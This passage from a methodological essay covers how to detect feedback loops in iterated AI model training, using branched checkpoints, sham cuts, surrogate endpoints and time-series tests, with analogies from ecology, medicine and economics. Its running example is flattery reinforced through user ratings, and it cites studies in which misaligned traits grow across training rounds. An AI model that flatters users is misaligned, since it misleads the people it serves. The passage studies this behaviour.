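Much of the noise in a comparison comes from differences between the chains before the cut. Researchers can remove some of it by branching. They copy a checkpoint, which is a saved set of a model's weights, then cut the loop in one copy and leave the other alone. They can repeat this with several checkpoints and average the differences within pairs.

Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, give the variance of such an average for simulated epidemics. In the terms used here, with n pairs,

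variance = (V(cut) + V(intact) − 2·covariance) / n

If both arms have a standard deviation of sigma and the copies' scores have a correlation of r, the variance of the estimated difference between the arms is 2·sigma²·(1 − r)/n. Pairing therefore multiplies the number of chains needed by (1 − r), so a correlation of 0.5 halves it.

The correlation between copies shrinks as they train separately. Suppose researchers branch from chains that have settled with the loop intact. If a chain is 10 points above average at the split, both copies start 10 points above average, but this shared deviation fades while each copy receives its own random shocks. The table gives the resulting correlation and the number of chains for a sigma of 12, again without dead time.

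| Rounds after the split | Correlation (r) | Chains per arm, unpaired | Chains per arm, paired | Total cost in chain-rounds, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 566 | 58 | 116 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 77 | 23 | 138 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 34 | 16 | 160 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 14 | 10 | 200 |
| 16 | 0.11 | 9 | 8 | 256 |

Pairing makes short runs attractive again, because one-round runs then take fewer chain-rounds in total than sixteen-round runs. Without pairing, they would take about four times as many. But the table leaves out the resources needed to produce 58 separate checkpoints, and a one-round test would find nothing if there were any dead time. A measurement error of 2 points would also raise the number of pairs needed from 58 to 74. A one-round test looks for an effect of only 2 points, which a small side effect of the intervention could easily produce.

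Real networks may drift apart faster or slower than this. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of an image classifier with the same data order and random choices, after slightly altering the weights of one copy. Changing a single weight at the start was enough for the copies to reach different solutions, judged by whether the error rose along the straight line between their final weights. Alterations made 0.5% of the way through training had a much smaller effect, and pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than untrained ones. However, more pretraining did not always increase stability. When they finetuned a language model on five tasks, copies that started from the longest-trained checkpoint diverged the most on two of them.

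*Same Loss, Different Gradients* (2026) describes branches that started with identical weights and saw the same data, but used update rules whose gradients differed by about one part in a thousand. After 1,000 updates, their weights had diverged substantially. Two models with different weights may still flatter equally often, so researchers should measure r on the behaviour they are studying.

The correlation between matched runs also depends on how much the intervention alters the run. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) compares simulations of childbirth with and without a treatment to prevent severe bleeding. Matched runs resembled each other more when the treatment reached 10% of women than when it reached 90%. So pairing helps least when the cut changes a lot, although large effects are also easier to detect without pairing.

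Giving both copies the same random choices after the split could keep r higher, but using the same seed may not achieve this. Buffalo and colleagues illustrate the problem with the example of a vaccine that has no effect. If the program draws one extra random number for each vaccinated person, every later event gets a different number than it did in the run without vaccination. A cut that changes the number of training examples can shift the draws in the same way. They avoid this by computing each random number from the identity of the event that uses it, much as Liu and Han recommend for text requests.

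Even a hundred pairs from one checkpoint show only how that model's descendants respond. The same limit applies when all chains start from one model. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes such conclusions about an artifact, meaning one trained model, from conclusions about the training procedure that produced it.

Sellam and colleagues pretrained 25 copies of BERT, an older language model, from different seeds. They measured how closely each model's use of pronouns followed the gender balance of occupations, and this correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 across seeds. After they trained every copy further on text with randomly swapped gendered pronouns, the range was 0.0 to 0.4. Because the ranges overlap, someone who compared one original model with one treated model from another seed could have concluded that the treatment strengthened the correlation. Comparing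 each model with its own treated version showed an average fall of 0.162 (p = 0.001). Researchers studying flattery could copy this design by taking one pair from each of many independent chains.

### Sham cuts and restored loops

Cutting a feedback loop often changes other things too. For example, if researchers simply delete the recent user ratings, the next model trains on less data, which alone might alter its behaviour.

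Roe and colleagues saw signs that a chain can be sensitive to the number of examples. In one setting, superstitious optimism grew when they created the first model from 24 examples, but decayed almost to zero by the sixth round when they used 26. In another, mystical and misaligned traits grew when each round used 30 generated documents, but held steady or decayed with 50. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since growth occurred in only 12 of 270 trials with generated documents and repeats with new seeds had already shown that it was fragile. Either way, researchers who cut a loop by removing a few examples could not attribute a drop in the trait to the loop.

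A *sham cut* deals with this by imitating everything about the intervention except the cut. In the real cut, researchers replace, say, 5,000 ratings of the current model's answers with 5,000 from a fixed archive. In the sham cut, they replace them with 5,000 other ratings of the same model's answers. The amount of data and the handling are the same, but only the real cut breaks the path from the model's behaviour to its successor. Comparing the real cut with the sham requires no more runs than comparing it with an untouched chain. A third, untouched arm would show whether the handling itself has an effect, but it would increase the number of runs by half.

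The archive could still differ from current ratings in topic, length or quality. Researchers can match it to current ratings on the features they know about, or repeat the experiment with a second archive. Buffalo and colleagues recommend a similar placebo for simulations, a treatment designed to do nothing. If it changes the result, the two runs were not properly matched, though an identical result doesn't guarantee that they were.

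Resetting the weights each round doesn't cut the feedback path either. Roe and colleagues trained models to prefer their predecessor's answers over the original model's. Traits often grew when each model continued from its predecessor's weights, but mostly failed to grow when every round restarted from the original weights. The predecessor's answers entered training in both cases, but resetting removed the carry-over of weights that let one round's changes add to the next.

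Researchers can also reconnect the loop after a cut and see whether the behaviour returns. In the flattery example, the score is 22.4 after 20 rounds without the loop. Once the loop is back, the remaining gap shrinks by only 5% a round, so the score reaches 31.0 after 13 rounds and 33.7 after 20. It takes 45 rounds to close 90% of the gap, about twice as long as the fall took, and any dead time lengthens all these waits.

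If intact chains have been running alongside the cut ones, restoring the loop adds little evidence against an unrelated trend, because the intact chains would already have shown it. Restoring the loop is mainly useful for checking that the cut did no other lasting damage. For example, if the archived ratings had damaged the model's ability to write praise, the score would stay low after reconnection.

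But a score that stays low is hard to interpret, because some self-reinforcing loops may need a minimum amount of the behaviour to start. If a model has stopped flattering altogether, users have no flattering answers to reward, so reconnecting their ratings changes nothing, even if the loop maintained the flattery before the cut.

*Silent Collapse* (Zhang, 2026) offers some evidence that the time a model spends in one condition affects how hard it is to restore. Zhang repeatedly trained a small language model on children's stories, including stories it had generated, until it deteriorated, and then tried to repair copies saved along the way. After a short repair with 0.5% real text, copies from rounds 2, 4, 6 and 8 had perplexities of 63.9, 57.3, 92.0 and 123.9 (lower perplexity means the model predicts unseen text better). Four times as much training with 10% real text brought all of them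 to between 36 and 42, so the late copies were harder to repair but could still recover. However, all four copies came from a single chain, and the stronger repair changed both the length of training and the share of real text.

### Testing one link at a time

In a feedback loop, the model's behaviour has to change the training data, and the data has to change the next model. Researchers can test each of these links in one round.

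To test the first link, experimenters take one version of the model that flatters a lot and another that flatters little, let users rate both, and compare the resulting data. This requires no training if the two versions already exist. In the running example, 40 more points of flattery in the model add 20 points of flattery to the data, or half a point for each point.

To test the second link, researchers copy one checkpoint, train the copies on data with different amounts of flattery, and compare the scores. Here each extra point of flattery in the data raises the next model's score by 0.1 points. Multiplying this by the first link's effect of 0.5 gives the loop gain, g = 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

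Researchers can make the second link easier to detect by exaggerating the difference in the training data. If one set of copies trains on data with a level of 0 and the other on data with a level of 100, the models will be 10 points apart after one round. With pushes of 4 points and a measurement error of 2, four copies per arm are enough. A realistic difference of 20 points in the data would separate the models by only 2 points and require 79 copies per arm. The exaggerated test needs fewer copies, but it relies on the effect being proportional, so that a fifth of the difference in the data produces a fifth of the change in the models.

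These tests work best for ruling out a path. If ratings hardly depend on flattery, a loop through ratings can't sustain it, and a twenty-round experiment isn't needed to show that. But the threshold for ruling out a path has to be very low, because a gain of only 0.05 accounts for half of the flattery in the running example.

Finding both links does not establish the loop, because the links may not connect. The medical review *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists this among three dangers identified by the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele. A drug might improve a blood marker in some patients while the marker affects survival only in others, so the drug saves nobody. In training, flattery might raise ratings mainly in conversations about poetry, while the next model learns to flatter mainly from conversations about personal problems. Each test would then find its link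 even though little flattery passed all the way round the loop. Researchers can guard against this by using the data from the first test in the second.

Even accurate one-round estimates can be misleading over a longer period. Suppose researchers want to know what happens to a 20-point deviation with the loop intact. If it shrinks by 5% each round, it will be 19 points after one round and about 7 after 20 rounds. If it grows by 5% each round, it will be 21 points after one round and about 53 after 20.

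Telling them apart in one round takes many copies. With the same noise as before and a 20-point knock, 154 pairs of knocked and undisturbed copies would give a 95% interval of about ±0.05 around the factor. If the estimate were 1.00, the researchers still would not know whether the deviation would mostly disappear or more than double over twenty rounds. Multiplying the factor across those rounds also assumes that it stays the same. A behaviour near the top of the scale has no room to keep growing, and the experiments on goblin habits suggested that a model's history can alter its response to new training.

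### Signs that appear early

Researchers could stop their chains sooner if some other measurement changed well before the behaviour did. Zhang proposes predictive entropy as such a measurement for *model collapse*, the deterioration of models trained repeatedly on their own output. Predictive entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words and low when it is nearly certain of one.

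In the main experiment, Zhang trained a small language model on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, and ran five chains, each with a different seed. The planned share of synthetic text rose from zero to 100% over the first four rounds after the initial training. Zhang measured entropy on 2,000 fixed prompts. In the median chain, entropy fell below half its initial value in round 4, and perplexity rose above five times its lowest value in round 6. Entropy crossed its threshold first in all five chains, by a median of two rounds.

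The length of that warning depends on the thresholds, since a halving is a much smaller change than a fivefold rise. A second experiment, using the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and Wikipedia text, shows this. Zhang reports one series of results for each of three treatments. The first did not limit the planned share of synthetic text, the second included 10% real text, and the third reduced the synthetic share when entropy fell. Each cell gives entropy, then perplexity.

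| Round | No limit | 10% real text | Mix adjusted to entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48, 30.9 | 3.48, 30.9 | 3.48, 30.9 |
| 2 | 2.64, 23.0 | 1.69, 32.9 | 2.80, 23.4 |
| 4 | 1.25, 50.1 | 1.79, 33.8 | 2.51, 21.5 |
| 7 | 0.87, 130.0 | 1.98, 31.9 | 2.55, 20.2 |
| 10 | 0.78, 208.0 | 2.21, 29.7 | 2.46, 21.0 |

With no limit, entropy started falling while perplexity was still improving. But by the time entropy had halved, in round 4, perplexity had already doubled from its lowest point. If collapse is defined as a doubling of perplexity, waiting for entropy to halve would have given no warning.

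Entropy gave a false alarm in the chain with 10% real text. It fell below half by round 2, yet the chain's perplexity never rose above 34.0 and ended slightly lower than it began. A researcher relying on entropy at round 2 would have judged this the worst of the three treatments and preferred to continue the one that later collapsed.

Zhang also tested entropy as a guide for adjusting the mix during training. In the TinyStories experiment, this prevented collapse in all five chains, with a final perplexity of 11.9. A constant mix with the same average share of synthetic text did slightly better, at 10.9. Zhang rightly points out that nobody would know the right constant in advance, but the result suggests that using less synthetic text prevented collapse, rather than the entropy-guided adjustments. A third experiment trained an image classifier on its own labels for 25 rounds, and entropy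 again fell before accuracy did. The work is a preprint by one author, who plans to release the code on publication.

There is also little reason to expect entropy to give early warning of flattery. When Roe and colleagues trained models to prefer their predecessors' answers, a related measure of how widely a model spreads its probability rose at first as the traits grew. It fell only in runs where the text became much less coherent. An experimenter waiting for entropy to fall would have missed the traits growing.

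### When an early sign can replace the outcome

Medical researchers have the same problem when a drug trial would have to wait years for deaths, and they call the earlier outcome they measure instead a *surrogate endpoint*. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, set the strict condition that a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome.

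A surrogate can predict the outcome very well and still fail this condition. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from breast cancer, in which some patients have no detectable tumour left after drug treatment before surgery. In a pooled analysis of 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those patients had relapses or other later events at less than half the rate of the others (hazard ratio 0.44). Yet treatments that cleared tumours in more patients did not reliably reduce later events. Across trials, the effect on tumour clearance explained only 3% of the variation in the effect on later events.

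Survival without recurrence was a much better surrogate for overall survival in 8 trials of a different kind of breast cancer treatment, with 21,480 patients, where the corresponding figure was 85%. It also saved years, because it took about 6 years for a fifth of patients to have a recurrence or die, and about 13 years for a fifth to die. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for reporting trials, accordingly recommends providing evidence that the surrogate is associated with the outcome in individual patients, and that a treatment's effect on the surrogate is associated with its effect on the outcome.

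For training loops, evidence about individuals would show that chains whose entropy falls sooner also deteriorate sooner. Evidence about treatments would have to show that an intervention's effect on entropy in round 3 predicts its effect on the behaviour in round 20. That would require several interventions, such as cuts, filters and different shares of real text, each with its own group of chains. Zhang's five collapsing TinyStories chains all received the same treatment, so they cannot provide this evidence. The GPT-2 results compare two interventions with no limit, and the early effects on entropy did not match the later effects on perplexity. At round 2, adding real text had lowered entropy by 0.95 and adjusting the mix had raised it by 0.16, but by round 10 both had reduced perplexity by nearly 180 points or more.

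Buyse and colleagues describe three ways in which a surrogate can predict the outcome in individuals but not the effect of a treatment on that outcome, and all three could occur here. An intervention may affect the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate, as real text perhaps did with GPT-2. Something else may drive both measurements; a poor starting model, for instance, may have low entropy and give bad answers later. People may also act on the surrogate. For example, developers who add real text whenever entropy falls will prevent the collapses that low entropy would otherwise have predicted.

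An early reading of the flattery score is the most obvious surrogate for the final score. Three rounds after the cut, the score has completed 27% of its fall, so researchers can estimate the full effect by multiplying the early effect by 3.7. The right multiplier depends on the carry-over, which affects how fast the score falls, so this method is only valid for recipes whose carry-over is known.

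The effect on an indicator must also be large enough to detect, which with ten chains per arm means at least 1.25 times the indicator's standard deviation between chains. Researchers can validate an indicator only by running many experiments to the end, so it saves time only in later experiments.

A validated indicator may later become less reliable. Buyse and colleagues report that across 10 trials in advanced colorectal cancer, treatment's effect on progression-free survival explained 98% of the variation in its effect on overall survival. In a later analysis of 22 trials, it explained 46%. They suggest the relationship weakened because doctors now have more effective treatments to offer once the disease progresses. An indicator that works for one training recipe would likewise need checking again when developers change how they collect data or carry weights forward.

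## Can a loop be detected by watching, without intervening?

Every design described so far requires retraining the models. Outsiders can't do that, and a company may not want to run twenty chains for sixteen rounds to answer a question about flattery. They usually have a record of just one series of models, which shows, for example, how often each version refused requests.

The usual way to look for a loop in such a record is to check whether the behaviour returns towards a level. For example, when developers hold the refusal rate near 40 by correcting a tenth of the gap each round, a rate that has drifted up to 50 tends to fall back. Without the correction, the rate would follow a *random walk*, in which the next change doesn't depend on the present level, so at 50 it would be as likely to rise as to fall. If high values in the record tend to precede falls and low values rises, something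 is probably holding the rate in place.

This clue is much less useful for a self-reinforcing loop. The flattery score loses 5% of any deviation per round with the loop intact and 10% with it cut, so the loop slows the return. An observer would have to recognize that the return is too slow without ever having seen the faster rate. Watching is more likely to detect a corrective loop, but even that takes a very long record.

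### How long the record has to be

Suppose the record covers T rounds and the refusal rate's distance from its level x* follows

x(t+1) − x* = phi·(x(t) − x*) + noise

Here phi is the correlation between successive rounds. It is 0.9 for the refusal rate, because nine tenths of any gap survives each round, and it would be 1 for a random walk. An observer can estimate phi by regressing each score on the one before. The standard error of that estimate is about √((1 − phi²)/T). Dividing the distance from a random walk by the standard error gives the test statistic, which we can simplify because 1 − phi² equals (1 − phi)·(1 + phi):

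(1 − phi) / √((1 − phi²)/T) = √(T·(1 − phi)/(1 + phi))

In an ordinary one-sided test, a statistic above 1.645 would be significant at the 5% level. That threshold is too low here, because a random walk often looks as if it were returning to a level. The Dickey–Fuller test, the standard test against a random walk, allows for this and requires about 2.86. Setting the statistic equal to 2.86 and solving for T gives

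T = 2.86²·(1 + phi)/(1 − phi) ≈ 8.2·(1 + phi)/(1 − phi)

In other words, the record must contain as much information as about eight independent observations, calculated with the formula used earlier to show how little information twenty rounds of one chain contain. The last column assumes a new model every two months.

| Correlation between rounds (phi) | Half-life in rounds | Rounds needed | Years needed |
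|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 25 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 3.1 | 74 | 12 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 155 | 26 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 319 | 53 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 1,628 | 271 |

Records of these lengths give only about even odds of detection, because the statistic's expected value just reaches the threshold. A bias described below makes the real odds slightly better. For comparison, raising the refusal rate to 60 and switching off the correction in half of the chains took at most 60 chain-rounds and had 80% power.

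### Why short records exaggerate the return

An observer who doesn't know the true level x* has to use the average of the record instead. The deviations from that average always add up to zero, so any stretch above it must be balanced by a stretch below. This makes the series look as if something were pulling it back, even when nothing is, and the effect is stronger in shorter records.

The estimate of phi in the equation above is too low by about (1 + 3·phi)/T on average. With a true phi of 0.9 and 20 rounds, the average estimate is about 0.72, which implies a half-life of 2 rounds instead of the true 6.6. With 100 rounds, the average estimate is 0.86, which still implies a half-life of only 4.7 rounds. A random walk observed for 20 rounds gives an average estimate of about 0.75, so it seems to close a quarter of the gap every round.

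The higher threshold of the Dickey–Fuller test protects against mistaking a random walk for a return to the mean. It doesn't correct the estimated speed of that return, so anyone who plans an experiment using a half-life estimated from a short record will choose runs that are too short.

### Does feedback regulate animal populations?

Ecologists have argued over this kind of evidence since the 1930s. When a population grows, food runs short and disease spreads more easily, so births may fall and deaths may rise. Ecologists call this corrective loop *density dependence*. A. J. Nicholson held that it keeps most populations within bounds. H. G. Andrewartha and L. C. Birch replied in 1954 that weather predicted population size better. In their study of thrips, small insects they counted in a rose hedge, temperature and rainfall explained almost 80% of the variation in the yearly peak.

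Ziebarth, Abbott and Ives (2010), in *Weak population regulation in ecological time series*, point out that the thrips are also evidence for Nicholson's side. If a population returns quickly to its usual level, last year's number has little influence on this year's, so weather explains most of the differences between years. In the equation above, new disturbances account for 1 − phi² of the variance, which is all of it at phi = 0 but only 19% at phi = 0.9. Strong dependence on outside events is therefore compatible with a strong corrective loop, and may even be a sign of one.

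Large databases of animal counts let researchers look for a return in many species at once. Brook and Bradshaw (2006), in *Strength of evidence for density dependence in abundance time series*, examined one series for each of 1,198 species, with an average of 22 year-to-year changes per series. They fitted two models without density dependence, one of them a random walk, and three with it. They then weighted each model by how well it fitted, with a penalty for complexity.

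The models with density dependence received 74.7% of the support. But three standard significance tests on the same records found density dependence in only 32.6% to 49.8% of species. When Brook and Bradshaw removed the random walk from the comparison, support for density dependence rose to 92.2%, so the result depends heavily on whether that model is included.

Low power could explain much of the shortfall in the tests. By the formula above, a test on 22 years of data has an even chance of detecting regulation only if phi is below about 0.46, meaning that the population corrects more than half of any deviation within a year. Many regulated populations recover more slowly than that, so the tests would usually miss them. The model comparison probably finds regulation too often, because its penalty for complexity doesn't fully allow for short random walks that happen to look like a return to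 the mean.

Brook and Bradshaw also found that the evidence for density dependence grew with the number of generations monitored. Density dependence received 21.4% of the support in a grizzly bear population with 38 yearly changes, which cover only a few generations, and 99.7% in the desert locust, with 104 yearly changes. A round of training corresponds to a generation, so a laboratory that measures one model's refusals every day for a year collects 365 numbers but observes no rounds.

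### Slower returns in longer records

Ziebarth and colleagues estimated how fast populations return after a deviation, instead of testing whether they return at all. They used two overlapping collections, one of 50 long series and another of 567 series with at least 20 years each. They called a population weakly regulated if its long-run equivalent of phi was above 0.9, which means that at least half of a deviation remains after about six years. In the first collection, 42% of populations were weakly regulated, and in the second, 35% were. The true shares are probably higher, because the methods tended to overestimate the speed of return.

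The average estimate of phi also rose with the length of the record, with no sign of levelling off. It was 0.6 for series of about 30 years and 0.85 for series of about 60 years, which lengthens the half-life from 1.4 to 4.3 years. The bias formula would account for a rise of only about 0.06, but Ziebarth and colleagues used a statistical criterion to select a model for each series, and selecting the wrong model tends to make the estimated return faster. Their estimates from simulated series also depended strongly on length. They concluded that even 60 years may be too short to characterise a population reliably.

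Sibly and colleagues had earlier found much stronger regulation in an overlapping set of records. Ziebarth and colleagues traced most of the disagreement to the earlier team's rules for selecting data, which had removed many of the longest series and left series that averaged 17.5 years.

A slow return also makes it hard to estimate the average that a measure returns to. Ziebarth and colleagues calculate that estimating the average of a population with phi = 0.9 takes 1,891 years of data to reach the precision that 100 years would give with phi = 0. Someone watching a refusal rate for twenty rounds might therefore be unsure whether it returns to 40, and also whether 40 is its true average.

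### Errors in counting

Counting errors can make a population seem to return to its usual size faster than it does. If observers overcount by chance in one year, the next count will probably be lower, which looks like a correction. Knape and de Valpine studied this problem in 627 series. According to *Weak signals, strong debates* (Johnson, 2024), they found that such errors could create the illusion of strong density dependence.

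Sampling error can make the half-life look much shorter than it is. Suppose the refusal rate receives random pushes of 2 points per round, so that its variance settles at 21. If researchers measure it with 400 prompts, sampling error adds a variance of 6. The correlation between successive measurements is then 0.9·21/(21 + 6) = 0.70, and the half-life appears to be 1.9 rounds instead of 6.6. With 4,000 prompts, the correlation is 0.875 and the apparent half-life is 5.2 rounds.

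Statisticians can include the counting error in the model and estimate it along with the other unknowns. The review *Detecting and estimating density dependence in wildlife populations (2012)* recommends this approach and says that methods which ignore uncertainty in population size should be abandoned. But each additional unknown leaves less power to identify density dependence, as Boettiger (2015) observes in *Gpdd Explore*, a set of research notes on Knape and de Valpine's analysis.

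Counting error doesn't always inflate the evidence for density dependence, however. In Brook and Bradshaw's data, median support for it was 87.0% in 83 species with accurate direct counts, compared with 71.2% in vertebrates with rougher indices. The two groups could differ in other ways, but if bad counts had produced most of the evidence, one would expect more support in the group with rougher indices.

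AI researchers have an advantage over ecologists here. Ecologists cannot recount the bears of 1975, but a laboratory that keeps its old models can retest each one with as many prompts as it likes. Retesting would remove most of the measurement error, though it would not make the record any longer.

### The next round and the long run

Johnson argues that part of the long dispute comes from confusing how far a population moves back towards its usual level in a single year with how fast a deviation disappears in the long run. The two are equal in the simple equation above, where only the last value matters. If a population also depends on its numbers two or three years ago, much of a deviation might disappear in the first year and the rest very slowly.

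Johnson fitted 26 models to each of 1,020 series, with a median length of 38 years. The models differed in how many past years they included and in whether they allowed for trends, counting errors or unusual shocks. In the table, a return is weak if a deviation takes about six years or more to halve, and strong if it halves within about a year. The ranges show how the share of populations in each class varied between models.

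| What Johnson estimated | Share with a weak return | Share with a strong return |
|---|---|---|
| Return within one year | 12–25% | 30–40% |
| Return in the long run | 12–50% | 1–45% |

The models make similar predictions for the next year but very different ones for the long run. In Johnson's example, a 63-year record of American black bears, all of the basic models predict nearly the same number of bears next year, but those that include more past years predict a much slower final return. The data seldom fit one model significantly better than another, so nobody can say which forecast is right. Restricting the analysis to series of 60 years or more did not solve the problem.

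Johnson concludes that ecologists will never be able to measure long-run regulation precisely from records of a single population. Part of the argument is that ecologists have kept changing their minds, and that economists have published nearly 2,000 studies on the similar question of whether shocks to a country's output are permanent, without agreeing. This history is a fairly weak reason to expect more failure, but the spread between models is strong evidence for Johnson's conclusion. A maintenance claim concerns the long run, so it falls on the difficult side of Johnson's distinction.

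Comparing how well several models predict new data might avoid the need to choose one in advance. In *Weak evidence of density dependent population regulation*, Gebreyohannes and Houlahan (2024) made this comparison for more than 16,000 populations from 14 datasets. They fitted two simple models with density dependence and two without, then predicted a year that was not used in the fitting. Neither model with density dependence predicted significantly better than both models without it in any dataset. They took this as a sign that such regulation is rare or weak, at least in the forms they tested.

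That inference is weaker than the number of populations suggests, because predicting one step ahead is a poor test for feedback whose effect builds up over many steps. With phi = 0.9, always predicting no change gives errors only about 3% larger than predicting with the exact rate of return. Estimating that rate from a decade or two of data could easily add more than 3% to the error, so a model that ignores the feedback may predict better even when the feedback is real.

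### A century of exchange rates

Economists faced the same difficulty with *purchasing power parity*, the idea that exchange rates and prices adjust until the same goods cost about the same in different countries. If it holds, the real exchange rate (the exchange rate corrected for price levels) should return to its long-run level after a disturbance. Studies of the years after most major currencies began to float in the early 1970s often could not distinguish the real exchange rate from a random walk.

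Some economists, including Jeffrey Frankel, therefore turned to much longer records. Froot and Rogoff (1994), in *Perspectives on PPP and Long-Run Real Exchange Rates*, used 200 years of commodity prices from England and France. By then there was broad evidence that deviations from PPP fade, and Froot and Rogoff give a consensus half-life of about four years.

That half-life corresponds to a phi of 0.84 per year, for which the formula requires about 95 years of data. Monthly data don't shorten this, because phi over one month is 0.986 and the formula then requires about 1,130 months, which is again roughly 95 years. Detection depends on how long the record lasts compared with the time a deviation takes to fade, and measuring more often doesn't change that.

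A significant test can also mislead, because a series can depart from a random walk without returning to a level. *The Real Exchange in the Short, Medium and Long Run* reports that annual data for the twentieth century reject a random walk because the real exchange rate returns to a level. Monthly data from the floating period also reject it, but because changes in one direction tended to precede further changes in the same direction.

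Long records also have a drawback, because the rules change over time. A century of exchange rates includes the gold standard, fixed rates and floating rates. In AI, 155 rounds at two months each would take 26 years, and no company is likely to keep its training recipe the same for that long.

### 837,989 conversations and three switches

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), Qiu, He and colleagues made the most ambitious attempt to find a training loop by watching. They suspected that language models learn opinions from users, repeat them to other users, and then learn them again from what those users write. If so, people's ideas should become less diverse over time.

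The study used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT through a third-party website over about a year. It extracted some 5.4 million concepts from these conversations and arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts at the tips and broad subjects nearer the root. To measure diversity, it scored pairs of concepts from users' messages by the size of the smallest branch containing both, from 0 for identical concepts to 1 for unrelated ones. The main analysis used only the 2.5% of concepts most concerned with morality, politics or religion.

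On the main measure, diversity fell overall in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5-turbo. Even a fall in both would have been weak evidence of a loop, because the site's users and their reasons for visiting could change over a year.

Qiu and colleagues therefore looked at the dates when the site replaced one version of a model with another. They had enough data for three switches, one to a new GPT-4 and two to new versions of GPT-3.5-turbo. In a *regression kink design*, researchers fit one curve to the data before a date and another to the data after it, and test whether the slope changes there. The reasoning is that most other influences, such as the gradual arrival of new users, change smoothly, so a sudden change in slope on the day of the switch would point to the new model.

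On the main measure, the slope of the diversity trend fell at all three switches (p < 0.05 for each). Qiu and colleagues repeated the analysis with five other measures. The results were consistent for the first GPT-3.5 switch, broadly consistent for the GPT-4 switch, and inconsistent for the last GPT-3.5 switch.

They also ran a separate regression on the most active 1% of users, to check that the bends did not come from people joining or leaving. It estimated how a person's diversity changed with the number of switches so far, controlling for the date, language, conversation length and other factors. The results, shown in the table, were less consistent.

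| Measure of diversity | Bend at the last GPT-3.5 switch | Effect of switches on active users |
|---|---|---|
| Tree distance, value-laden concepts (main) | down, p < 0.05 | down, p = 0.07 |
| Tree distance, all conversations | down, p < 0.05 | down, p = 0.50 |
| Tree distance, without automated messages | down, p = 0.15 | down, p = 0.35 |
| Depth in the tree, value-laden | down, p = 0.41 | down, p = 0.98 |
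| Spread over topics, value-laden | up, p = 0.06 | down, p < 0.05 |
| Difference between conversations, value-laden | down, p = 0.63 | down, p < 0.05 |

All six estimates for active users are negative, but only two are significant, and neither of those is for the main measure. The agreement among the six is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they come from much the same conversations. Qiu and colleagues call the results moderate support.

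The number of conversations hardly helps with the biggest weakness, which is that there were only three switches. Whatever else happened around one of those dates, such as a school holiday or a link from a popular forum, affected thousands of conversations together. For the average bend over three switches, the variance is roughly

V(dates)/3 + v(conversations)/N

where V(dates) is how much bends vary from one date to another for reasons unrelated to the loop, and N is the number of conversations. As with extra test prompts, extra conversations would shrink only the second term.

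A p-value below 0.05 at one switch means that the bend is larger than the scatter around the curves would usually produce. The bend may still be no larger than those on ordinary dates, because a slowly wandering series bends often. If we treat each switch as one observation, three downward bends out of three would occur by chance one time in eight. A t-test on three values would require an average bend of about 2.5 standard deviations. Five bends, all in the expected direction, are the fewest that could pass a one-sided sign test at the 5% level.

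Even three may be too high a count, because the new GPT-4 and the last GPT-3.5 version both have 0125 in their names, for 25 January. If the site adopted them at about the same time, one outside event could have bent both curves. Researchers could find out how common such bends are by running the same test on many dates when no model changed.

Even a genuine effect of the switches would not establish a loop. A new version may narrow what people write about because it is better at some tasks, or because it refuses others. A loop requires that the new model learned what users had picked up from the old one, and the conversations don't show whether this happened. WildChat may not have been part of the training data. Qiu and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter as long as WildChat's users resemble ChatGPT's users in general.

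They are open about most of these limits. They describe the results as early evidence, acknowledge that other events could have affected the series, and say they "aren't yet certain why there are such drops". They recommend randomised experiments, which companies could run on their own chatbots and outsiders could run with a browser extension that changes what a chatbot shows some of its users.

### A hundred simulated users

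Qiu and colleagues also built a mathematical model and a simulation to show how the loop could work. In the mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 people estimate an unknown quantity. The AI learns from people's opinions and broadcasts a summary, which people treat as independent evidence even though it contains their own views. They therefore count the same evidence twice, and the AI then learns from their updated opinions.

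Let lambda1 be the weight that the AI gives to each person's opinion and lambda2 the weight that each person gives to the AI's. If (N − 1)·lambda1·lambda2 is above 1, the double counting grows each round, and the group becomes very confident in a wrong answer. Otherwise it converges on the truth. With a hundred people and one AI, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cross this threshold. The flattery equation has the same kind of threshold at rho + g = 1, beyond which a deviation grows instead of fading.

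For the simulation, Qiu and colleagues gave 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model, opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. In each of 200 rounds, every copy consulted an "authority", played by the same model, that could see the group's opinions. The copies then updated their own opinions. On all four topics, opinions that were divided at the start clustered near one extreme by the end. They report the same result in 8 runs with different topics and starting opinions.

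The agents in a run influence one another, so the simulation provides 8 observations, not 800. Even if all 8 runs converged, the usual 95% interval for the true convergence rate would extend down to about 63%. The instructions may also have encouraged the outcome, since the authority was told to choose one of the existing beliefs, and the agents were told to take an unambiguous stance and not to call the issue complex.

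More importantly, the simulation has no arm with the loop cut. An authority that ignored the group and repeated one fixed opinion might also have drawn 100 trusting agents together. Comparing the two kinds of authority would show whether the feedback matters. The comparison requires no retraining, so it would be inexpensive, but even a clear result would apply to conversations between fixed models and not to iterated training.

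### A return does not identify its cause

Even 155 rounds of refusal rates with a clear return to 40 would not show that the developers' corrections caused the return. As with recovery from a knock, an outside cause with the same carry-over would produce a statistically identical record.

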